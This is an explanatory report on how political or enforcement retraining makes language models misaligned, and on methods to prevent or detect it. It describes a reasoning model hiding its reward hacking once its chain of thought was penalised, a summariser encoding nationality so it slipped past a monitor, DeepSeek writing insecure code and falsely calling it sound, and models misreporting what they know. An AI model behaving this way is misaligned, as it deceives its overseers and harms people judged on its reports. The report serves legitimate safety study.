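Newer models may be less prone to becoming sycophantic. In EMERGE, the two most recent models became barely more sycophantic after training on bad examples, though that training did not reward them for pleasing anyone. The comparison with obedience also depends on how the model is made obedient. Refusal editing involves no ratings, and a model trained to comply on a fixed set of accurate reports has no chance to learn that a pleasing falsehood gets a higher rating.

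### Whether the knowledge is lost or only unexpressed

A government that finds its retrained model writing false reports would want to know whether the model has lost the correct information or still has it but no longer outputs it. In the second case, the model should be easier to repair, and a well-chosen question might elicit the correct information.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, studied how fine-tuning affects one kind of honesty, admitting that a question has no known answer. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a set of factual questions and answers, it was much more likely to invent an answer to an unanswerable question than to admit that it could not answer. The obvious explanation is that its training questions all had answers, so it never practised saying it did not know.

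They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations whether a question was answerable. The probes did well, so the fine-tuned model still had some internal signal that separated the two kinds of question. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment, which suggests that the signal had survived in much the same form and that fine-tuning had changed how it affected the answer. Much of the lost honesty returned after the model was trained to admit ignorance for only 60 weight updates. This supported the explanation, because a model that had really forgotten where its knowledge ended would probably have needed longer.

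A probe can pick up a signal that the model doesn't use. Unanswerable questions often contain a false assumption or a made-up name, so a probe might be detecting the odd wording. The quick recovery is better evidence, although it could also come from the model learning a new habit of refusing odd questions.

Shi and colleagues then repaired the model by resetting selected weights to their original values. These weights mattered a lot for admitting ignorance, mattered little for the new task, and had changed a lot in training. The researchers also made small corrections so that the old and new weights worked together. On questions about things that do not exist, the model's score for spotting unanswerable questions rose from 35.5 to 71.9, while its accuracy on the new task fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%. On one of the five tests, though, the repaired model became worse at refusing only the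 questions it should refuse, so part of the gain came from refusing more in general. Across all their experiments, the method recovered about a third of the honesty that fine-tuning had removed.

Liang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their shop assistant, which they describe as more "uncommitted" to reporting the truth than confused about it. Its private estimates of whether a product had a feature changed much less than its claims did.

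The strongest evidence that the knowledge survives comes from Herbster and colleagues, who made a dishonest model more honest without training it. They used steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. To find a direction for honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a program, and the person affected asks about it. They had the model answer each question twice, once told to report truthfully and once told to deflect, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier gave them a direction v, scaled to length one, and a threshold m separating dishonest activations from honest ones.

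For each word or piece of a word, with activations h, they measured how far h points along v, which is ρ = h · v. If ρ was at or above the threshold, they left the activations alone. Otherwise they moved them to a target value s on the honest side:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

If m is 2 and s is 5, a word with ρ = 3 stays as it is, and a word with ρ = 1 moves by 4 along v. This method adds to a direction only where the activations fall short, and an operator can turn it off. Refusal editing permanently removes a direction for every input.

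Steering raised the honesty score of the model trained on risky financial advice from 46.2% to 79.4%, and a gentler version of the method raised it to 74.6%. Herbster and colleagues took the steering direction from the original model, so the bad training had apparently not moved it. Steering worked about equally well on the model without bad training, raising its score from 53.6% to 81.2%. It is a general push towards honesty, and nothing suggests that it undoes the specific change the bad training made. The stronger version also reduced Llama's performance on general tests, while the gentler one mostly did not.

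Steering a model towards honesty would have a different drawback for an office that harasses dissidents. Herbster and colleagues also had models play Among Us, a game in which a few impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew. When they steered the impostors towards honesty, the impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5%. A model steered the same way would presumably be bad at forging obituaries, so the office would have to turn the steering off when the model deceives outsiders and back on when it reports to the office.

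These studies make it likely that a fine-tuned model often retains information that no longer appears in its answers, but they do not show that this always happens. The false summaries Halloran found after compliance training may have come from a loss of skill, since his test did not check whether the models could produce the correct facts when prompted another way.

An officer can't necessarily get the truth by asking for it. When the customers in the shop asked, the trained model told them what they wanted to hear. Researchers found its internal estimate only by putting the question in a multiple-choice format and reading the probabilities. An enforcement model trained on officers' ratings is most likely to answer falsely when a question sounds like an officer's. A better test would be a neutral question from someone else about a file the model has no reason to connect with a charge.

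### Penalising what the model admits

Another way to check a reasoning model's report is to read its chain of thought. If the model wrote there that the officer wanted to charge Orsk and that it should leave out the phone record, anyone who read this would know the summary was slanted. A ministry that found such remarks might be tempted to train the model not to write them.

Google did something like this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

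During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

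In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It was a single small run, and Google did not use the resulting model in any product. The company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, did not sabotage safety monitoring in separate tests designed to tempt it to do so, though on rare occasions in training it had tried to game its grading.

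The same thing can happen in the report itself. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which one copy of a model summarised loan applications and a second copy approved or rejected them based only on the summaries. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, so the summaries passed the monitor and the second copy could still tell which applicants to reject.

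Smith and colleagues doubt that the model planned this and think it more likely picked up a reflex of writing harshly about some people. For anyone relying on the summaries, a reflex is just as bad as a plan and perhaps harder to detect, because there may be no plan for the model to reveal. A police force might build something similar without meaning any harm. If a ministry rewarded a summarising model for arrests and, to keep up appearances, penalised any mention of a suspect's religion, the model could learn to describe believers as evasive and everyone else as cooperative. A minister reading the summaries would find no reference to religion and might conclude that believers really are more evasive.

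## What happened in released models adjusted for political ends

Laboratory studies compare a model before and after a known change. Outsiders can rarely do this with the models people use, because companies keep most of the training secret. They can still look for side effects in models that a government or an owner has evidently steered towards a political line. In the best-known result, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned certain groups or places that the Chinese government treats as threats. This is worrying, but it does not show that political training caused the insecure code.

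### Insecure code for Tibet

The American security company CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks in areas such as web development and cryptography. It varied only the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), adding phrases about who the code was for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) covers 121 versions of the prompt, each run five times with every task, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. An AI judge scored the security of each program. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 programs that a person also scored.

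When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, and when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. In one example, R1 wrote a secure program for PayPal payments when the prompt named no customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it left secret values in the code and wrote invalid PHP. It then falsely told the user that the program followed PayPal's best practices. CrowdStrike does not describe asking R1 separately whether the code was safe, so the claim could as easily be a hallucination as a lie.

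R1 also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Before refusing, it often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, sometimes including pieces of code. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so the refusals did not come from a filter on DeepSeek's app or website.

The increase from 19% to 27.2% probably overstates the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the second prompt also mentioned an industrial control system. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported a rate of 22.8% for such systems when the prompt named no group or place, according to Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*. If each prompt produced 250 programs, 22.8% and 27.2% correspond to 57 and 68 flawed programs. If the programs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter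 of the time.

CrowdStrike says that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong had statistically significant effects, presumably across many prompts, but does not publish the overall rates. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects the company picked its most striking result. CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises one below the findings, so it benefits when people worry about insecure code.

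### Why the cause is unknown

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause was emergent misalignment. By this explanation, training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and those associations made its code worse.

To test this, researchers would need to know what political training R1 received and compare R1 with a model that had the same training without the political part. DeepSeek has published neither the training details nor such a model. The pattern also fits broad misalignment imperfectly, since R1's ordinary code was nearly as secure as a Western model's, which Uren puts at 16% vulnerable. The misalignment would have to appear only when certain words were present. The experiments with requested flawed code showed that this is possible, but R1 could also have learned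 bad associations with those words in pretraining.

The highest rate of unsafe programs, 42.1%, occurred when the Islamic State was to run the industrial control system. This supports the simpler explanation. Western models also refuse to help the Islamic State, so a model hardly needs Chinese political training to associate the name with harm.

Slashdot relays other explanations from the Washington Post. DeepSeek may have sabotaged the code on government orders, or the examples of code from places like Tibet may have been worse. Any odd political detail may also distract a model from the task. CrowdStrike compared requests for a Uyghur website and a football fan club's website, and found less severe flaws in the fan club's. But a football club is neither unusual nor political, so the comparison doesn't rule out distraction. A better one would use a separatist group that China doesn't oppose.

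Huawei retrained R1 to avoid politically sensitive and harmful content, and says the new version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, lost less than 1% of its performance, according to The Standard. This may allow a better test, because running CrowdStrike's prompts through both versions would show whether the extra training made the code worse when a prompt mentions Tibet. Huawei's figure suggests that political training need not reduce general skill much, but an average over ordinary benchmarks could easily hide a fault that a few words trigger.

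### Newer models

The closest thing to a replication is *What's in America's Code?* (2026), for which the American defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. When Booz Allen stated in the prompt that the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen also used prompts about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong but published no vulnerability scores for them, so CrowdStrike's main result has still not been properly replicated.

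The two studies are partly inconsistent. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for American customers in CrowdStrike's test. If political loyalty made Qwen write bad code for an American agency, it apparently didn't have that effect on DeepSeek's R1.

Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but it urges the US government to ban Chinese models and promotes its own ability to test them. The write-up also contradicts itself, because the technical appendix states that the Chinese models refused tasks directed against China "in all cases", while its chart shows average refusal rates from 8% to 80%.

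Outside experts disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant, told Fox News that real government programmers would be unlikely to name their agency in a prompt, and that the evidence did not support the stronger claims. The AI researcher Lennart Heim found the study credible, and thought the flaws were probably a side effect of political fine-tuning and not very large in practice. He added that a coding agent could identify its user from other text, such as a licence notice at the top of a file, even if the prompt didn't name them. The same would be true of police work, where a case file usually names the suspect's religion or organisation even if the officer doesn't mention it.

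### Rules for the public and work for officials

Chinese companies have good reason to train their models politically. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, a company must submit 2,000 test questions on various risks, including violations of "core socialist values", before it offers a model to the public. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within official limits, and may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. CEIAS thinks the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. If so, a company could pass with a model that answers questions about cooking and avoids anything resembling politics.

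Refusing political questions suits a public chatbot, but officials have to deal with the forbidden topics. A censor needs to know what a banned slogan means, and a police analyst needs to know why people are protesting. Pan and Xu found in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that models from China refused political questions much more often than foreign ones. CEIAS puts the refusal rates at 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones. When the Chinese models did answer, they sometimes disputed the question, left out important facts or invented some.

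The training also affects answers to questions that aren't about China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan, which it analysed separately. The topics ranged from food to the treatment of political opposition. Many answers stopped discussing the country and repeated official Chinese positions instead. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The table shows how often content about China substantially displaced the answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

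| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Chinese officials would mostly work in Mandarin, so the second column matters more to them. If the same rates applied, a foreign ministry analyst who asked DeepSeek 100 such questions would get about 75 answers largely about China. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, found a similar language gap in an earlier Kimi model, which agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

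CEIAS asked each question only once per language and had Claude score the answers. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The host can greatly affect a model's answers. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the public release of DeepSeek-R1 answered questions about China differently from the mostly Western comparison models, but the version on Amazon's cloud service did not. Training alone may therefore not explain CEIAS's results, and a police force running its own copy of a model could get different answers.

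The same models are more helpful with propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts based on harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources, excluding claims that an AI model with web search had rated true. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated or strengthened the claim in 61.7% of its responses. But when the claims were factual and critical of China, all but one of the Chinese models complied less often than with matched harmless claims, by 55 to 78 percentage points. This might suit an office that harasses critics abroad, but not a censorship office, which could want realistic examples of dissent to train its filters on.

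In these tests, the models that gave more political answers were not the ones that wrote less secure code. Kimi K2.5 gave the most political answers in the CEIAS test, but its code did not get worse for an American agency. Qwen's answers were among the least affected, yet a Qwen coding model had by far the largest rise in vulnerabilities. The comparison is weak because the Qwen models and the prompts differed between tests, but it is some evidence against the idea that more political training leads to worse code.

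Officials may be able to avoid the problem, because the approval process covers services offered to the public and an agency could train a separate model for its own analysts. Analysts could also read a model's reasoning. CEIAS cites a 2025 paper by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara which found that DeepSeek's reasoning sometimes contained sensitive facts that its final answer left out. Further training can also weaken the censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, trained from the first, answered that there was evidence that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

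Such a model would be useful to an analyst but awkward for the agency that ordered it, because someone would have to approve a tool that gives officials information the government publicly denies.

### Grok's new instructions

A company can also change a model's politics without training it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently changed Grok's instructions, telling it not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. In its apology, xAI blamed the changed instructions, not the underlying model. It said the instructions had been active for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. xAI removed the instructions.

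Instructions are part of the text a model reads and do not change its weights. If xAI's account is right, deleting a few lines was enough to undo the damage. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the operator has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy to reverse it. Instructions are also easier to test, because the operator can run the same request with and without a suspicious line.

The episode is therefore poor evidence about fine-tuning, and it may not involve emergent misalignment at all, since the model was partly following an instruction to match the tone of extremists. The episode does show that a short instruction can have much broader effects than its author intended. For example, a police chief who tells a model not to worry about offending suspects might get case summaries full of insults.

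Grok also produced flattery of Musk, a failure that would matter more to a ruler. According to Uren, in November 2025 its answers rated Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. He says this made him wonder how far to trust its answers on matters that affect Musk's interests. A ruler whose model flattered him would have the same reason to doubt its reports that protests were small.

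### Evidence from police work

Chinese police have started using models of this kind. *DeepSeek*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reports that police in Chengdu connected DeepSeek to their data centres. A later Jamestown article says that police are exploring it for surveillance, data analysis and report writing. Neither account establishes that the police retrained the model. *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, counts more than 100 government bodies that have adopted DeepSeek, some apparently just because others had. It warns that invented answers could lead to bad decisions, but it covers government services in general and gives no police case.

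No publicly documented failure in police use appears to involve a retrained model. The nonexistent football match in the West Midlands report came from an ordinary commercial tool. The EdgeRunner study measured how much skill an edited military model lost, but it did so on test questions rather than in service.

The lack of known failures is weak evidence that retrained models are reliable. Police forces seldom publish their mistakes, and those that retrain a model for political work have even less reason to. Many failures would also be hard to recognise. If a retrained model left Orsk's phone record out of her summary, anyone who later noticed would probably blame a careless officer, unless the force had kept the original model and reran the file through it.

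## Whether the damage can be prevented or detected

A police force that keeps the original model can use it to rerun suspicious files and also to help prevent emergent misalignment, since some prevention methods hold the retrained model close to the original. Other methods change the examples the model learns from. In laboratory tests, the better methods remove most of the misalignment with only minor drawbacks. None removes all of it, and some of what remains appears only when a request resembles the training data, which most requests to an enforcement model would. Checking the model's reports can catch some of the remaining misalignment, but only if the checker knows the right answer.

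These studies deal with damage from bad training examples. None of them trained a model only to accept orders.

### Penalising drift from the original

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises a model only for failing to predict the training answers, so the model may change in any way that makes those answers more probable. A developer can add a second penalty for drifting from the original model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives each possible next word a probability q and the retrained model gives it p, the divergence is

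D = Σ p log(p / q)

added up over all the words. It is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the original model gives "guilty" and "innocent" an even chance as the next word, and the retrained model gives them 90% and 10%. Then D is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. Training minimises the ordinary penalty plus λD, where λ sets how heavily drift counts.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares this penalty with several other methods of letting a model learn a narrow bad behaviour, such as giving subtly wrong legal advice, without becoming malicious on other subjects. An office that deceives the public but wants honest internal reports has the same problem.

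They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on four sets of bad examples: flawed code, and harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table shows averages over the four sets. The ideal method for this office would have low figures in the first and last columns and a high figure in the middle column.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers on the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
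|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% good examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% good examples, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty prevented over 90% of the general misalignment, but it also nearly halved the behaviour the training was meant to teach, because it penalises every change, wanted or not. In one test, the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic signs, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. The model got 30% to 38% of these problems right after ordinary fine-tuning, but no more than 1% with the penalty. A ministry might have similar trouble teaching a model an internal code that gives familiar words new meanings.

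The arithmetic may be an extreme case. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, where it had started from zero, the penalty slightly improved its score. More generally, the protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread after only a little further training without the penalty. A ministry could therefore train a model carefully and lose the benefit when a provincial office trained it again.

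Preventive steering adds a direction associated with evil answers to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the direction is already there, training does not have to build it into the weights. This method gave the lowest rate of general misalignment, but it weakened the narrow behaviour and failed badly with reinforcement learning. On school mathematics, a small Qwen model scored 66% before training, 91% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 38% after reinforcement learning with strong steering. A ministry that uses reinforcement learning to train its model should probably avoid preventive steering.

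### Mixing in good examples

Mixing other data into the training set worked best overall. The simplest version adds ordinary requests with good answers. Adding 5%, or about 270 good examples to 5,400 bad ones, was enough to prevent most of the general misalignment while leaving the narrow behaviour intact.

Kaczér and colleagues got a better result by choosing the good examples. They first trained some models to be misaligned, using other subjects than the one they meant to protect against. For each candidate example they then measured the average penalty per word that the good answer earned from the misaligned models, L₁, and from the original model, L₀. The score was

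s = (L₁ − L₀) / (L₀ + ε)

where ε is a small number that stops very low values of L₀ from distorting the ranking. If the original model earns a penalty of 1.0 on an answer and the misaligned models earn 1.5, the score is about 0.5. If they earn 1.05, it is about 0.05. The first example is more useful, because a model that drifts towards misalignment will predict it badly and training will pull it back.

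Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, since misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. The researchers removed the refusals because they made the model's general answers less coherent. A police force would also have reason to remove them, because they would teach the model to refuse again.

The selected examples cut general misalignment by 94% on average, but the remaining rate, 1.0%, was still about twelve times the original model's. The method worked less well on a larger Qwen model with 32 billion weights, where misaligned answers fell from an average of 30.3% to 4.5%. Adding more good examples reduced the rate further. Each figure comes from a single training run. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that no method is perfect yet, since none fully prevented general misalignment while fully keeping the narrow behaviour.

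Still, the method requires few resources, and its code is public. A provincial police department that could fine-tune a model could probably also mix in a few hundred good examples.

### Taking out the worst examples

A force could instead clean its training data, but it would need to know which examples to remove. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that some bad examples do much more harm than others. They trained OLMo 3 7B, a small model, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. Afterwards, about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned.

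They then estimated each example's influence. Training on an example pushes the weights in some direction, and they compared that direction with the one that makes misaligned answers more probable. The closer the two directions were, the higher the example's score. To test the scores, they removed examples and retrained the model twelve times for each selection.

Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on only 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, made the contrast larger. One selection produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another only 20%.

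So a ministry that deletes half its misleading case summaries might make the model worse if it deletes the wrong half. Even the 20% is far from safe, and the examples with little influence on general misalignment also seem to teach the narrow behaviour less well. When the researchers trained on the least influential fifth, bad answers on career advice itself fell from about 95% to just under 80%.

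A police force would find it hard to use this method on someone else's advice, because the ranking depends on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what makes an example influential. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities changed the misalignment rate much less than selecting by influence.

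A filter that looks for malicious text would miss some problems. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on crude jokes about bodily functions, presented as preferences, and 4.5% of its coherent answers were judged misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues measured a similar rate, 4.0%, in a small Qwen model trained on flawed code, though the models and judging differ in some ways.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a broader kind of screening, in which a language model reads the training set before anyone uses it and reports any pattern that could lead to misalignment, without a fixed list of faults. Its instructions include looking for replies that are normal on most requests and bad only when a certain name, date or topic appears. In a training set built from case files, the model might flag that summaries leave out alibis only when the suspect belongs to a banned church.

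### Repairing a model, or starting with a sturdier one

If the training has already gone wrong, a developer can retrain the model on good examples. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's behaviour with a few hundred of them. Repairs that use even fewer examples may fix less than they appear to. In *An Emergent Mirage*, about 40 good examples seemed to repair a model, but most of the effect came from the length of the answers.

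Another option is to stop the bad training early. Nadaf reports that Schreiber and Goldstein found this removed misalignment from one model but only suppressed it in another.

OpenAI has tried to make models more resistant to harmful training before it begins. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations covering 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and rewarded replies that showed the traits. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and usefulness than a model that received the same amount of ordinary training. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the representative tests they checked, so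 the gains depended on rewarding the traits.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a baseline model. On a medical test, its score fell by 0.31 and the baseline's by 0.35. The model had learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the baseline, but its general behavior had worsened much less.

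This would suit a government that wants to teach a model one bad habit without damaging the rest of its behavior. However, the baseline in this experiment had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance might therefore come from a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind.

They also tested resistance to harmful instructions, this time against a baseline with equal training. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the new model's from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to an instruction to be careful. The same resistance might frustrate a government that wants to persecute people, since a model that stays fair under pressure could be a poor tool for doing so. The government might try rewarding truthfulness and openness to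 correction but not fairness, though the study did not test whether the traits can be separated this way.

### Faults that appear only in certain files

A model that passes ordinary tests may still misbehave in certain contexts, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They found it after mixing, after later retraining, and after inoculation prompting (telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is wanted).

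In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The rest were for other dishes and were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

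The gap was larger with flawed code. Mixing good conversations into GPT-4o's training data kept misaligned answers below 0.4% on the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was flawed code. But when the researchers added an instruction to format each answer as a piece of Python text, a GPT-4o model trained on only 20% flawed code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and the corresponding GPT-4.1 model did so 31.2% of the time.

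This casts some doubt on the best method in the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, because that method also mixes in good examples, though it selects them. Dubiński and colleagues did not test mixing with selected examples, so nobody knows how much misalignment it would leave in the contexts that matter.

Later retraining worked better. After training on flawed code and then on 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction. This was about ten times the rate without the instruction, but below the 25.0% for the model trained on a mixture with 90% flawed code. Retraining was less effective in Anthropic's study of reward hacking, which was closer to commercial training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training in that study ended the misalignment in ordinary chat but left up to 70% of it on some tasks the model carried out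 as an agent.

Inoculation left the most unexpected triggers for bad behavior. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on flawed code with an instruction to be a malicious assistant. It later gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", and did so especially often when told not to worry about offending politically correct people, an instruction similar to one xAI had given Grok. In another experiment, they trained models to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and some of them also did so when told never to. So if a ministry trained a model on slanted summaries with an instruction to leave out anything that helps the suspect, later telling the model never to leave out such information might bring the omissions back.

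Two changes to the training data weakened the effect, and a government with a skilled team could make both. Training GPT-4.1 on its own replies instead of another model's reduced its rate of misaligned answers under the training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training data included the written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier version without reasoning.

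For an enforcement model trained on misleading case summaries, the trigger may simply be a case file. Dubiński and colleagues think that a tester who has not seen the bad training data is unlikely to guess what triggers the fault. A police force that trained the model itself has an advantage over such a tester, because it knows what the data look like and can put its test questions on the same forms. It would not have this advantage with a ready-made obedient model it had downloaded, because it would know neither the data nor the trigger.

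Some methods search for hidden faults without knowing the trigger, though they need access to the weights. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by briefly training a small fraction of the model's weights on examples of it. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up unusually fast. The tester still has to suspect the right behaviour, and the choice of how many weights to train matters a great deal.

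*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes finding the difference between the retrained and original models' average activations on a standard set of requests. The tester deletes the direction given by this difference and checks whether the bad behaviour stops. Deleting random directions should not stop it. To set an alarm threshold, the tester needs examples of models known to be sound or misaligned.

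### How many reports to check

The most direct way to find misreports is to check reports at random. If a model misreports with probability p, the chance that one report is sound is 1 − p. If the checks are independent, the chance that n reports are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one misreport is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Misreport rate | Chance of finding at least one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
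|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |

If a model misreports at a low rate p, an inspector needs to check roughly 3/p reports for a 95% chance of finding at least one misreport. So if the inspector checks 300 reports and finds nothing wrong, the true rate could still be close to 1%. In a ministry that produces a million reports a year, that would be 10,000 misreports.

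Many laboratory tests are too small to find rare faults. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a model repeatedly during training with 72 questions, one answer each, and treats a misalignment rate above 6% as dangerous. If all 72 answers count, five must be misaligned to exceed that threshold. A model that gives misaligned answers 3% of the time would exceed it in only about 7% of tests. The method is reasonable for catching a model that is going badly wrong, but it gives little evidence about whether one report in a hundred is false.

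The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every misreport, but he can easily miss a summary that misleads using only true statements, for instance by leaving out Orsk's phone record. If he recognises only half of the misreports, the rate he can detect is p/2. At a true rate of 1%, 300 checks then give him a 78% chance of finding one, and he needs about 600 for a 95% chance.

Random checks are an inefficient way to find faults that appear only in certain kinds of cases. Suppose a model misreports only on files about illegal marches, where it does so 10% of the time, and one file in a hundred is about a march. The overall misreporting rate is 0.1%, so an inspector who samples from all files needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one misreport. If he suspects the march files and samples only those, he needs 29. Checking 300 reports from one station on one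 day would also work poorly, because they may all involve the same kind of case and reflect the same officer's habits.

An inspector who finds one misreport can't conclude that the retraining caused it, because the original models make mistakes too. They made many in Halloran's test of council summaries. To find out whether retraining did harm, he has to compare the error rates of the original and retrained models. If the original model gets 30% of summaries wrong and the retrained one 33%, he needs about 3,800 summaries from each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that difference from luck. Running both models on the same files would reduce the number somewhat.

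### When nobody knows the right answer

All these calculations depend on someone being able to tell a true report from a false one. Anyone with clearance can check a summary against its file, for example by opening Orsk's file and seeing that her phone was 200 kilometres away. It is much harder to check whether the file itself or the model's assessment of her is right.

In open court, other people do much of this checking. A defence lawyer looks for the alibi, a witness objects to a misquotation, and a journalist finds the leaflet with the wrong date. In secret police work, most of these people don't see the file. The nonexistent football match in the West Midlands report was easy to expose because match records are public. A private meeting described in an informant's note has no such record, and the only other people who know what happened are the ones the police suspect.

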